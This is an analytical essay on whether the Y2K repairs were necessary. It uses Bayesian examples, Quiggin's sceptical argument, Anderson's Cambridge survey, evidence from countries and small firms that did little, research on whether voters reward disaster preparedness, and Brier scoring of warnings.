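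The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for Y2K. Suppose we initially think the danger is equally likely to be severe or mild. If organisations repair their systems, the chance of a quiet outcome is 0.9 when the danger is severe and 0.99 when it is mild. Without repairs, the chances are 0.1 and 0.95.

It helps to imagine 1,000 countries, 500 with a severe problem and 500 with a mild one.

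| | Quiet countries with a severe danger | Quiet countries with a mild danger | Share of quiet countries where the danger was severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country repairs | 450 | 495 | 450 ÷ 945 = 48% |
| No country repairs | 50 | 475 | 50 ÷ 525 = 10% |

A quiet outcome lowers the chance that the danger was severe from 50% to about 48% if everyone made repairs, and to about 10% if nobody did. With repairs, quiet is almost as likely under a severe danger as under a mild one, so it is weak evidence of which one we faced. Without repairs, quiet is nine or ten times more likely under a mild danger.

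People also started from different opinions, and the rule shows what should happen to them.

| Chance of severe danger beforehand | After a quiet outcome with repairs | After a quiet outcome without repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 48% | 10% |
| 90% | 89% | 49% |

A sceptic at 10% and a worrier at 90% would still be 80 points apart after a quiet outcome with repairs, even if they agreed on every other number and reasoned perfectly. This is probably part of the reason the rollover changed so few minds and the argument about Y2K has lasted so long.

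A bad outcome would have been much more informative. Among the 1,000 countries that made repairs, 55 have serious failures, and the danger was severe in 50 of those, or 91%. But repairs make such failures rare, so the likely outcome is a quiet New Year, which is weak evidence. If we average the 48% and the 91%, weighted by how often each outcome happens, we get back to the 50% we started with. The average has to match the starting figure, because otherwise we could have revised our estimate before seeing the outcome.

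### How good the repairs had to be

The calculation depends heavily on the 0.9 chance that repaired systems stay quiet when the danger is severe. If the repairs were mediocre and the chance was only 0.5, a quiet outcome would lower the probability of severe danger from 50% to 34%. If the repairs were so late or poor that the chance was 0.1, the probability would fall to 9%, about the same as if nobody had done anything.

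Some people, like Marcoccia, warned that the repairs would not be enough. Anyone who believed this in 1998 expected a bad outcome if the danger was severe, and should have been surprised by a good one. They could have concluded that the repairs went better than they expected, that the danger was smaller, or some of each. But if they said in 1998 that the repairs would be too late, they could not say in 2000 that the repairs obviously explained the result without admitting that they had been wrong about something.

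The actual rollover was also a mixture of the two rows in the table. American federal agencies reported that nearly all their critical systems were ready, while many small firms and, according to the committee, whole countries had done far less. The quiet outcome is much stronger evidence about the threat for organisations that did little, which is why sceptics have emphasised them.

"Severe" and "mild" are also crude categories. The fault could have been a serious danger to billing systems and a trivial one to telephone switches, so a single probability for "Y2K" averages over risks that had little to do with each other.

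### The opposite mistake

Anyone can say that preparation prevented a disaster. Suppose a firm sells a town a worthless coating for its bridges, and no bridge collapses. The firm can say that the coating worked. If the council objects that the bridges were never going to collapse, the firm can reply that the council has fallen for the preparedness paradox. An honest engineer could give the same reply about a coating that did work, so the reply isn't evidence that a coating worked.

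By Bayes' rule, a quiet outcome lowers the chance that the danger was severe, as long as quiet is at least slightly likelier when the danger is mild. This happens in every row of the tables above, though the drop is very small when repairs are good. So somebody who thought in 1999 that the danger was probably mild has no reason to think it was probably severe because nothing much happened in 2000.

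A quiet outcome can be evidence against the idea that the danger was severe and the repairs were useless. Here is another illustration with invented numbers.

| Possibility | Chance beforehand | Chance of a quiet outcome | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe danger, repairs work | 25% | 0.95 | 32% |
| Severe danger, repairs do not work | 25% | 0.1 | 3% |
| Mild danger | 50% | 0.95 | 64% |

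(The last column does not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) The chance that repairs averted a disaster has risen from 25% to 32%, and the chance that the danger was mild has risen from 50% to 64%, so people who hold either view can truthfully say that the rollover supported it. Both chances rose because a third possibility, which hardly anyone still defends, became less likely. The odds between the first two are still 2 to 1 in favour of a mild danger.

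Many defenders of the repairs go further and treat the quiet outcome as proof that the repairs worked. Kayyem told NPR that the effort "was actually successful because nothing happened on January 1". Sceptics make the same mistake when they treat the quiet as proof that the repairs were unnecessary. The Senate's resolution thanking Bennett and Dodd for averting a catastrophe has the same weakness as Kayyem's claim. Both may be right, but the quiet outcome alone doesn't prove it.

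Some defenders had better arguments. On 12 January 2000, an opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, claimed that early work had prevented serious problems. It mentioned kidney dialysis machines from a Swedish manufacturer that would not have run a necessary cleaning cycle in 2000. A fault found in a particular machine is evidence that the danger was real, whatever happened on New Year's Day. It does not show how common such faults were, though, or how much harm they would have done before somebody noticed.

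Time quoted Peter de Jager, who had given some of the earliest warnings, as saying that there was a problem and that "for the most part, we fixed it". The same article repeated the argument that industries do not spend $100 billion on nothing. The spending is reasonable evidence of what executives believed, but at best weak evidence about the danger itself. Executives were also under pressure from auditors, lawyers, customers and Congress, and some of the money bought computers that companies would have bought a few years later anyway.

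The most convincing example in Kayyem's interview is the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, which struck the Fukushima and Onagawa nuclear plants. Fukushima melted down. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre and, she says, was hit harder, but its staff had prepared to shut it down safely and it did not melt down. The plants differed in other ways, but comparing them shows roughly what happens to a plant that prepares less well. Defenders of the Y2K effort need evidence of this kind, because a quiet night alone doesn't show that the preparations prevented failures.

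### What Americans thought of the repairs

Polls do not show that the public turned against the repairs after the rollover passed quietly, as it should have if the paradox describes how people really think. On 28 December 1999, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*, 59% of Americans considered the warnings a necessary precaution and 38% an unnecessary overreaction. After the rollover, CBS News' *Poll* found that 63% credited the lack of problems to the time and effort spent on fixing them, while 32% thought the problems had not been serious to begin with.

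Different pollsters asked different questions, so the four-point difference is not meaningful. But support showed no sign of collapsing, even though only 1% of people in the CBS poll had experienced any problem themselves. After two years of news about programmers working on the fault, most people seem to have easily connected the work with the result.

Gallup's poll question did not distinguish between people's reasons for expecting a quiet New Year, although the headline could easily be read as an example of the paradox. Only 37% of the public had expected major disruption from computer errors, and there was none, so the others were right about the outcome. They may have thought the fault was trivial, or they may have thought the repairs were good.

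Opinion was very different a generation later. YouGov polled 1,000 American adults in January 2024, and even those who said they had been worried about Y2K were much more likely to call it an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources than an effectively managed one. "Effectively managed" was the choice of 25% of people who had been worried and 9% of those who had not. The public may have forgotten the repairs and remembered that little went wrong. If so, the paradox comes more from memory fading over years than from a mistake people make at the time. But YouGov asked a different question, some of its respondents were children in 1999, and people's memories of how worried they were 24 years earlier are not very reliable. In the same poll, Americans were more likely than not to approve of how computer companies, banks and the government had handled the problem, although many thought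 the preparation had been a waste.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Psychologists call the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, instead of by what people knew when they made it, outcome bias. The best-known evidence that something like this affects politics comes from American elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county presidential votes from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending and damage estimates. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county after the government had spent more there, allowing for each county's usual conditions and national swings in each election.

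Voters rewarded relief spending, but the researchers detected no reward for preparedness spending. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, and the researchers calculated that one extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. As one might expect given these incentives, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

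This pattern was expensive if their other estimate is right. Counties that had received more preparedness money later suffered less damage, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next four years and about $15 altogether. They reached the $15 figure by assuming that the protection wears out by 6% a year and that the money could have earned 4% elsewhere. The $7 figure has a wide margin of error, from somewhat under $2 to about $13 when calculated from the published figures, but even the low end would make preparedness worth the money. They also warned that their estimate was an average and that the next dollar would probably prevent less damage, since governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

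The researchers considered five explanations for why voters didn't reward preparedness spending, and one is essentially the preparedness paradox. Voters cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation, whereas someone who receives a relief cheque knows exactly what it was worth. But the researchers did not test this explanation directly, and one of their results suggests a simpler one. Voters rewarded relief only when it went to individuals. Relief that paid for shared benefits, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did, even though it followed a disaster that everyone had seen. So voters may just have liked receiving money. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would have rewarded a personal payment for prevention.

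The researchers also described how concern fades. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% named flood protection as the top concern. Some of the drop, but probably not most of it, came from asking residents for one priority instead of two.

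### The challenge to this finding

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that researchers have been wrong to infer from election results that the public does not care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% said the government should put prevention first, while 20% chose relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The answers were similar in 2023, when people were thinking less about COVID-19.

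They also ran an experiment on votes. Each person rated a series of imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had increased spending on prevention or relief, and all of these had also raised taxes and cut other programmes. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

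People often show more public spirit in surveys than in the voting booth, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real votes. They found 11 general election referendums since 1990 in which a state legislature had asked voters to approve spending solely for natural disaster preparation. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums. With only 11 cases, the difference amounts to about one referendum, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the public dislikes paying for prevention. Only one of the 11, a 2006 flood bond in California, had a statewide poll beforehand. In that poll, 59.6% of those with an opinion said they would vote for the bond, and 64.3% of voters did.

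The two studies can both be right. People in the experiment learned about the governor's spending on prevention and relief in the same way. In real life, television covers the relief after a flood, but a strengthened levee that holds is not news. Voters can't reward work they never hear about, even if they would approve of it. Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, fits this account. It gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for local preparedness work and made a point of involving residents and businesses. The Democrats, who held the presidency, improved their vote by 1.9% more in those counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000, though Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain it.

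Other research also points to a lack of information. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) summarises a study in which people opposed preparedness spending because they knew little about its advantages over relief, or were mistaken about them. Personal experience of a disaster made no clear difference. According to 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, state legislators typically overestimate how much their voters care about help after a disaster.

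None of these studies tested the preparedness paradox. The surveys asked people whether they wanted to pay for protection against a future disaster, and the election data measured whether voters rewarded spending of any kind. To test the paradox, researchers would have to describe a danger and the preparation for it, vary whether anything bad happened, and see whether a quiet outcome made people think the danger had been smaller. People who strongly favour a new levee might still wonder, after ten years without a flood, whether the town had needed it. The Y2K polls come closest, because people already knew that the rollover had passed quietly when they were asked about the preparation. Their answers went about two to one against the paradox.

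## Overreaction or success: the evidence from those who did little

Comparing countries, firms and schools that prepared less with those that prepared more gives some indication of what would have happened without the preparation. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) used this comparison to argue that organisations had wasted most of the money they spent specifically on Y2K. He had already expressed scepticism before the rollover, in a September 1999 newspaper article called "Y2K bug may never bite".

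### Quiggin's argument

He relies on four claims:

- Organisations cope with computer errors all the time. Where they cannot tolerate a failure, they install independent backups or equipment that fails safely, such as level-crossing gates that drop when the power goes off.
- Equipment with embedded chips is very unlikely to need the right date for anything essential, because a brief loss of power would reset its clock and stop it.
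- No critical system failed in 1999, although many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year.
- Italy, eastern Europe, small firms and schools did little about the fault and had few problems.

He concludes that fix on failure (repairing a system only if it breaks) would have been enough for most systems, but not for a few critical ones that must run continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation. People who repeat the argument often leave out this exception. Freakonomics' *Was the Y2K threat real, imagined, or invented?*, a short blog post, asks whether every small business and poor country could have caught every bug, and suggests that well-paid programmers had reason to exaggerate.

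Quiggin argues that simple programs must have got dates wrong in every leap year since the early 1960s, and that nobody had noticed serious trouble. This is mostly sound, though he cites no record of those errors. The aluminium plant whose control system shut down on the last day of 1996 is a counterexample, but one known stoppage in nine leap years isn't many.

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, gave a better example in *The Millennium Bug*, a paper he finished three weeks before the rollover. Computer makers had sponsored research claiming that the average firm could not survive for long without its systems. Then, in the early 1990s, an IRA bomb in Bishopsgate destroyed the systems of hundreds of London firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days, but nobody reported a firm going out of business. However, those firms could buy new machines from suppliers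 whose computers still worked, whereas people feared that Y2K would make everyone's computers fail at once.

The claim about chips is too strong. The refinery faults and the Swedish reactor test show that some equipment depended on the date, although the tests of late 1999 suggested that date-dependent chips were rare. John Koskinen, who ran the President's Council, explained in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the risk was mostly in the software controlling the equipment. The system that set the cycle of runway lights, for example, depended on the date, although the chips in the lights did not.

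### A survey in Cambridge

Anderson also had data from his own university, with just over 150 departments, institutes and colleges, about 7,000 staff and an annual turnover of £300 million. It treated patients, flew aircraft, ran particle accelerators and fed and housed students, so he considered it a good stand-in for small and medium-sized businesses.

In July 1998 he had told the departments that the country faced a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of lesser disruption in some regions, and a 60% chance of indirect disruption from business failures overseas. That left a 20% chance of no measurable damage. He said the 5% was only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

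The departments then listed and checked their systems, and reported back in early 1999. Most systems were fine. The rest fell into five groups:

- Most of the faulty ones, mainly personal computers, needed only somebody to reset the date by hand after New Year.
- Some would show a wrong date that did not matter to their users, such as a heart monitor whose tapes doctors interpreted straight away.
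- Some were instruments that researchers had built themselves, and a late repair would inconvenience nobody else.
- Some would have failed, but the manufacturers had supplied patches in time. All the expensive equipment with a fault, such as the magnetic resonance scanners, was in this group.
- Some would fail and could not be patched, so the university replaced them. They included several radiation counters, two door-access systems and three intruder alarms.

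Even in the last group, Anderson found no system that would have caused a catastrophe if nobody had noticed the fault until January. If an electronic door failed, a locksmith could fit a metal lock in half an hour. The most worrying case was an accounting system whose replacement was running late, but departments could run two copies of the old system, one for orders placed before the New Year and one for orders placed after. Anderson's laboratory wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month and could have written them by hand. He concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing.

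This evidence is valuable because he collected it before the rollover, by looking at the systems themselves. But he didn't say how many systems the departments had checked or how many fell into each group. More importantly, he set aside the systems that manufacturers had already patched. He thought they had done this to avoid being sued by customers. So the survey shows what would have happened to a customer who did nothing while its suppliers did a great deal. He was also still worried about big banks. In 1986 he had worked for one that was installing an American accounting package with two-digit years. The bank changed the package so much that it could not install the corrected version later, and had to spend a fortune on repairs.

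### What Italy, South Korea and Russia did

Sceptics cite Italy because it was rich and heavily computerised. Its government launched a Y2K programme in January 1999, and the cabinet undersecretary Franco Bassanini apologised for "starting this a little late", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*. Quiggin reports that the official committee first met in February, and that its head thought only 15% of Italians knew what the Y2K bug was. In September the Senate committee was still particularly worried about China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. A British task force advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year.

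But Italy did spend money on Y2K. International Data Corporation estimated that it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, a figure that Thomas quotes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center. That was about $97 per telephone line, half the American figure for that year. The comparison overstates Italy's relative effort, because the United States did most of its spending before 1999. The same firm put total American spending at $134 billion, or about $780 per line. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, it spent about an eighth as much per line as the United States.

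Quiggin writes that Italy confined its repairs to critical systems. If so, Italy roughly followed the policy he recommends, and its quiet New Year is good evidence for that policy. It is weaker evidence that the fault was harmless, because Italy had repaired the systems that could do the most harm.

There is much less information about the other two countries, South Korea and Russia. The Conversation says they did little, but gives no figures. Anderson had heard from his contacts that Korean companies were doing nothing while British firms like BT and Unilever spent more than £100 million each. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that most analysts believed Russia had spent less per head than the United States, but did not say how much less. Outsiders could easily misjudge Russia. Some feared that its gas exports would be disrupted, but the Finnish gas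 company, which bought all its gas from Russia, publicly and correctly dismissed the concern, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center.

These countries did have failures. Thomas lists Italian courthouse computers that got prisoners' dates wrong by 100 years, and a South Korean court that summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. Both sound like faults that somebody corrected within days.

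Quiggin also claims that only English-speaking countries had widespread public concern and a large official response. This is wrong, or at least badly exaggerated. Sweden spent more per telephone line in 1999 than the United States did, and some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had matched American spending per head. Ipsos (1999) surveyed people in 21 countries that December. Among those with an opinion, 76% in South Korea, 70% in Japan and 62% in France expected at least some economic damage, compared with 37% in Britain and the United States and 38% in Australia. This may be partly because governments in the English-speaking countries had spent months telling people that the repairs were nearly finished.

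### Why the late starters got through

Stuart Umpleby (2001), a management professor at George Washington University, recalled that people who had followed the subject were surprised by how smoothly the rollover went. Software projects that start late usually finish late. Before the rollover, Computerworld's *Report Y2K glitches likely impact limited* quoted an analyst who called the idea that Italy and Spain could suddenly be ready "ridiculous".

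One explanation is that these countries had done more than outsiders knew. The Senate committee thought observers had underestimated both the repairs made in the last two months of 1999 and the influence of multinational companies. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a press article from January 2000, reports that Motorola's $225 million budget paid for help to its Asian suppliers and for overtime to support radio and paging networks in Italy. In the same article, John Hamre, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, admitted that Pentagon analysts might have assumed the rest of the world did business as Americans did. If this explanation is right, Quiggin's comparison group is smaller than he thought.

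Cheap measures also worked. Many organisations abroad set their clocks back, ran equipment by hand or kept extra staff on duty. The committee mentioned these measures to explain why its forecasts had been too gloomy, but they also support Quiggin's argument. Running a pump by hand until somebody fixes the controller is a planned form of fix on failure. These measures would have been less useful to a bank, which can't put the wrong year on its loans or calculate millions of balances on paper.

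Some countries had fewer systems that were vulnerable to Y2K. Koskinen said that many power and telephone systems in developing countries used analog controls, with gauges instead of digital readouts, and so faced no major risk. E-Commerce Times reported that the Center had already cited the limited use of digital controls as a reason for optimism before the rollover. Quiggin rightly calls this explanation absurd for a country like Italy. He also argues that less advanced countries should have suffered most because they relied on old mainframes. That may be true of their banks and ministries, but not of power stations controlled with gauges and levers, which don't process dates.

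The last explanation is spillover, meaning that the work of others protected the unprepared. The Conversation argues that suppliers sent software patches all over the world, so even those who did nothing were safe. This is only partly convincing, because owners had to install the patches, and the shops that charged customers repeatedly in January 2000 had not installed a free patch.

Shared knowledge probably mattered more. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts. About a year of testing found no problem with them, so anyone who started later could ignore them. In mid-1999 the chemical manufacturers' association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure that listed the systems at risk and explained how to fix them. The World Bank held seminars for developing countries in 1998 and gave them grants and a tool kit for managing the problem.

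Quiggin objects that such "piggybacking" is inconsistent with the official story, in which organisations had to check vast numbers of individual devices. The example of the lifts answers this fairly well, since one careful test of a model can spare thousands of owners from testing it. His second objection is harder to answer. He asks why Australia didn't wait and use other people's work, if Italy could. A small country could have let the Americans go first, but this only works if somebody does go first, and in 1997 nobody could be sure that the answers would arrive in time or be reassuring.

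### Spillover in the Bayesian example

Spillover changes how much we can learn from a country that did little and stayed quiet. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a quiet outcome without repairs cut the probability of severe danger from 50% to about 10%, mainly because an unprepared country had only a 10% chance of staying quiet if the danger was severe.

Suppose that other people's tools, patches and test results raise the 0.1 to 0.5. Of 500 countries with a severe danger, 250 now stay quiet, and of 500 with a mild danger, 475 do. The danger was severe in 250 of the 725 quiet countries, or about 34%. The result for other amounts of spillover is:

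| Chance that an unprepared country stays quiet if the danger is severe | Probability of severe danger after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (no spillover) | 10% |
| 0.3 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.7 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 49% |

Nobody has measured the spillover, so we don't know which row applies. If the spillover was strong, countries that did little are hardly better evidence than countries that did a lot.

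A sceptic could reply that there were dozens of quiet, unprepared countries, not just one. If each had an independent 0.5 chance of staying quiet under a severe danger, five quiet countries would reduce the probability that the danger was severe to about 4%. But the countries weren't independent. They bought equipment from the same manufacturers and used the same tools and test results, so whatever protected one probably protected the others. If they were all protected or all exposed together, five quiet countries would be no stronger evidence than one, and the probability would still be 34%. The true figure is somewhere between 4% and 34%, and the sceptic's case gets stronger with each quiet country whose systems had little in common with the rest.

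### Small firms and fix on failure

Small firms are a better comparison group than countries, since there were millions of them and surveys had found that many planned to do nothing. In its final report, the President's Council tried to explain why so few small firms had reported trouble. It said, in a passage Quiggin quotes, that firms of all sizes tend not to report faults they fix quickly. The public had heard about almost none of the failures companies had before the rollover.

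Quiggin answers that, if so, most small firms had successfully used fix on failure. I think he wins this exchange, although neither he nor the Council had a count of failures in January. If a fault is so small that customers never notice it, it doesn't matter much whether the owner repaired it in December or January. His claim that schools had few problems is also plausible, but he cites no survey of schools.

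It is unclear how far this applies to larger organisations. Koskinen said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000) that most of the businesses at risk had five or fewer employees. A firm that size usually runs software that thousands of others have bought, so when it breaks, the supplier has probably already written the repair and waiting does little harm. A large bank runs millions of lines of its own code, which nobody else will repair. If all the banks had waited, they would have been competing for the same programmers in the first week of January, while their customers could not use their accounts.

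Koskinen also pointed out that federal agencies had begun coordinated work in 1995 and were still working on their systems in the middle of 1999. He said Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its systems, including those that paid benefits and wages, would have stopped without repairs. This is the county's own estimate of a disaster it had just avoided, so it may be too high. We can't check it against a comparison group, because no big bank or large American county is known to have done nothing.

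### Did 1999 show what would happen in 2000?

Quiggin's most original argument uses the failures in 1999 to estimate those in 2000. The Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, so about twice as many should follow in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin wrote, the best estimate for 2000 was zero, even if nobody made any more repairs. Anderson observed that all the dates in 1999 on which pundits had predicted trouble passed "without even a ripple". These were 1 January, 9 September, and the days 180, 90 and 30 days before the rollover, when systems that handled dates that far ahead would first process a date in 2000.

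Failures can still happen when the best estimate is zero. Statisticians often model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing no events is e^(−λ), where λ is the average number. If λ is 3, that chance is about 5%, so after a year with no critical failures we can rule out averages above about 3 with 95% confidence. If 35% of failures come in 1999 and 65% in 2000, we should expect 65 ÷ 35 = 1.86 times as many in 2000, which puts the upper limit for that year at 3 × 1.86, or about 5.6.

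Five or six critical failures is a very low upper limit for a problem that some people expected to end civilisation. The limit would be lower still if some of the 65% fell before 1999 or after 2000, as Gartner also expected. But the faulty British card terminals of late December 1999 could reasonably count as one critical failure, and counting one failure instead of none raises the limit for 2000 to about nine.

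The assumptions behind the limit are a bigger problem, because repairs were part of the reason 1999 was quiet. Programs that looked furthest ahead were due to fail first, so sensible owners repaired them first. If repairs prevented nine in ten of the critical failures due in 1999, the average without repairs could have been as high as 30 that year and 56 in 2000. Quiggin replies in effect that some of the organisations that began their 2000 financial year in 1999 were poorly prepared. This is a good point, but he does not say how many there were or what systems they ran.

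The calculation also assumes that failures happen independently, so it does not hold for failures with a common cause. If one faulty component would bring down 20 critical systems, the limit of five or six applies to the number of faulty components, and more than 100 systems could fail. The chance of a completely quiet 1999 would be the same whether each faulty component brought down one system or 20.

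Finally, the 1999 experience mostly involved accounting and other business programs that handle future dates. A controller that reads only the current date would not show a Y2K fault until the rollover. Gartner's timeline, which the Senate committee reprinted, has a separate spike for embedded systems at the rollover. Quiggin's argument about embedded systems depends on his claim that they did not need the date, and test results are better evidence for that claim than the small number of failures in 1999.

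The lack of failures on 9 September 1999 is weaker evidence than it looks. People feared the date because some programmers had used a row of nines as a code for special records, and Quiggin himself calls the prediction purely speculative. If there was never much reason to expect failures that day, their absence reflects the judgment of the people who predicted them more than the risk from two-digit years.

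### Total and marginal spending

"Was the money worth it?" can mean whether the whole effort did more good than doing nothing, or whether the marginal spending was worthwhile. Marginal spending is the last part of the budget, which went on the least important repairs. A hypothetical firm with 100 systems shows how different the answers can be.

| Systems | Cost of repair | Expected loss without repair |
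|---|---|---|
| 10 critical systems | $10 million | $50 million |
| 90 minor systems | $9 million | $2 million |
| All 100 | $19 million | $52 million |

The whole programme saves the firm $33 million, but it would have saved $40 million if the firm had left the minor systems alone. The programme was a success even though nearly half the money was wasted. Many arguments about Y2K are between people looking at the whole programme (the bottom row) and people looking at the minor systems (the middle row).

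Quiggin's evidence is mostly about the middle row. Koskinen's warning that "the world as we knew it would end" if everybody had stopped work in early 1998 is about the bottom row. His one claim about marginal spending was that no bank, power company or telephone company he knew thought it could have done as well with half the money, but he was relying on the people who had spent it. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, the Commerce Department had expected companies in competitive markets to accept the risk of some failures instead of repairing everything. It is hard to tell whether they did, because nobody published a comparison of costs and benefits. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long, although the government estimated spending at A$12 billion.

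Timing also limits how much anyone could have saved. Quiggin says the evidence was good enough early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year. By International Data Corporation's estimates, only about a quarter of American spending took place in 1999. Even if every American manager had shared his reading of the evidence by New Year's Day 1999, about three quarters of the money would already have been spent. To show that the earlier spending was wasteful, he has to rely on his general arguments about computer errors and chips, which were available at the time but which few tests had confirmed.

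### Blame, lawsuits and the incentive to overspend

Quiggin thinks consultants took advantage of an existing concern rather than tricking everybody. The main problem, in his view, was managers' lopsided incentives. A manager who recommended fix on failure would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame if anything broke. A manager who recommended repairing everything was safe, because if nothing happened, the repairs could be credited.

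The threat of lawsuits strengthened the incentive to repair too much, especially in the United States. Juries have little sympathy for a firm that ignored a known risk, and the Y2K risk was easy to understand. Quiggin thought that anyone suing a firm whose systems failed after it skipped repairs was virtually certain to win. Nobody expected to be sued for repairing too much. Society would have gained from more sceptics, but each sceptic would have borne the losses from being wrong.

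People who disagreed with him about the repairs described the same pressure. Koskinen said that after a major failure in January, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right" would not have been acceptable. Umpleby reports that the manager of a large British project expected the effects to be small but didn't tell his superiors, because he needed their support to make changes. At Cambridge, some departments listed computers for replacement that others said needed only a new date, and one asked for a new microwave oven for its staff room.

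For years, however, managers had been rewarded for ignoring the Y2K fault. When Anderson's boss at the bank warned in the 1980s that the new accounting package would start to fail in 1999, the response was "vitriolic", because the directors had already approved the package. He resigned in February 1987. Some of the later pressure to repair may only have made up for those earlier incentives.

Some officials did have reasons to be sceptical. In March 1999 the Australian Treasury told the cabinet that a foreign ministry paper on Y2K was "overly pessimistic", according to The Canberra Times. The ministry had cited estimates that up to half the world's governments and companies would have at least one critical failure, and that the cost could reach $3.2 trillion. The Treasury thought the impact would probably be small, partly because firms knew the date in advance and could plan for it, and it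 was puzzled that the ministry considered Germany and Japan high risks. The Treasury was right on both points, though the government spent A$544 million on its own preparations. Anderson had heard that the British Treasury also refused to believe in the problem. A finance ministry's job is to resist spending, so these doubts fit Quiggin's theory that people respond to incentives, but they fit less well with his conclusion that nobody involved in policy had a reason to challenge the dominant view.

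Lawsuits are also only part of the explanation. Quiggin says the English-speaking countries reacted most strongly because the risk of lawsuits was considerably smaller in countries without a common-law tradition. But Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands don't have that tradition, and they spent heavily. The Center found that countries that depended more on computers spent more, which is a simpler explanation.

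### Twenty-five years later

In *Y2K*, a blog post for the 25th anniversary, Quiggin wrote that "no one much has changed their mind" and that the question would probably never be resolved. People who had worked on the repairs still considered them a success, sceptics like him still pointed out that nobody had evaluated them properly, and the public was confused. He mentioned the spillover reply, which he called "some form of herd immunity", but did not answer it. He also wrote that the American report had concluded that fix on failure was the right approach for small firms. His 2005 article shows that he inferred this from the Council's words. The Council had said only that most problems could be fixed without people noticing.

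Thomas took the other side in 2017, arguing that people were wrong to cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings. But he agreed that suppliers, journalists and some religious groups had exaggerated the threat, as had people trying to get attention and speed up the repairs.

The readers' comments under Quiggin's post are more useful than most of the published debate. A software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems in the late 1990s said his team had found faults that would have affected companies testing samples from millions of patients. Even a short stoppage would have left a backlog of perishable blood samples, some needing urgent tests. Quiggin did not dispute this, and replied that for big organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, Y2K was "a big deal" and the repairs were a success. His complaint was about places like the government body on whose board he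 had sat, which mainly produced reports and had no such systems, but was advised to check everything down to the microwave ovens.

Another commenter raised the tax on capital gains, which depends on how long an asset has been owned. Finding the fault meant reading millions of lines of old code at every financial institution, and missing it would have meant wrong tax bills and lawsuits. Quiggin answered that calculations like this go wrong all the time and that people mostly correct them afterwards. By then the two sides agreed about GPS satellites and pathology laboratories, and about microwave ovens, but they still disagreed about the many systems in between, where a fault would be expensive and embarrassing but could eventually be fixed.

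## How to score a warning after the harm has been prevented

People who argue about Y2K often want to know whose forecasts were accurate. The standard way to score ordinary forecasts doesn't work for a warning about what would happen if nobody acted, because somebody did act. Some parts of such a warning can still be tested.

### The Brier score

Weather forecasters had argued for more than half a century about how to check their work when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now called the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

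In June 1998 Bennett estimated a 40% chance that the power grid would fail after 18 months of further work. The work went ahead and the grid held, so his score is (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. Someone who had said 5% would score 0.0025, and someone certain of failure would score 1. If the grid had failed, the three scores would have been 0.36, 0.90 and 0.

The quiet rollover hardly counts against Bennett, because a 40% forecast means the event is more likely not to happen. Scoring works best on the average of many forecasts, and there was only one rollover, so his score proves little.

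Forecasters also expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Suppose Bennett believed the probability was 40%. If he said so, he could expect a score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. If he said 10% to calm people down, or 70% to frighten them into working, he could expect 0.33, which is worse. But this holds only if the forecaster cannot influence the event, and Bennett was trying to influence it.

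### Forecasts that change the outcome

At the same hearing, Bennett said that if the rollover came that weekend, the grid would certainly fail. Scoring this against what happened in January 2000 would give him a 1, the worst possible score, which would be unfair because the rollover did not come that weekend. But if we leave it unscored, anyone can predict any disaster "if nothing is done" without hurting their score.

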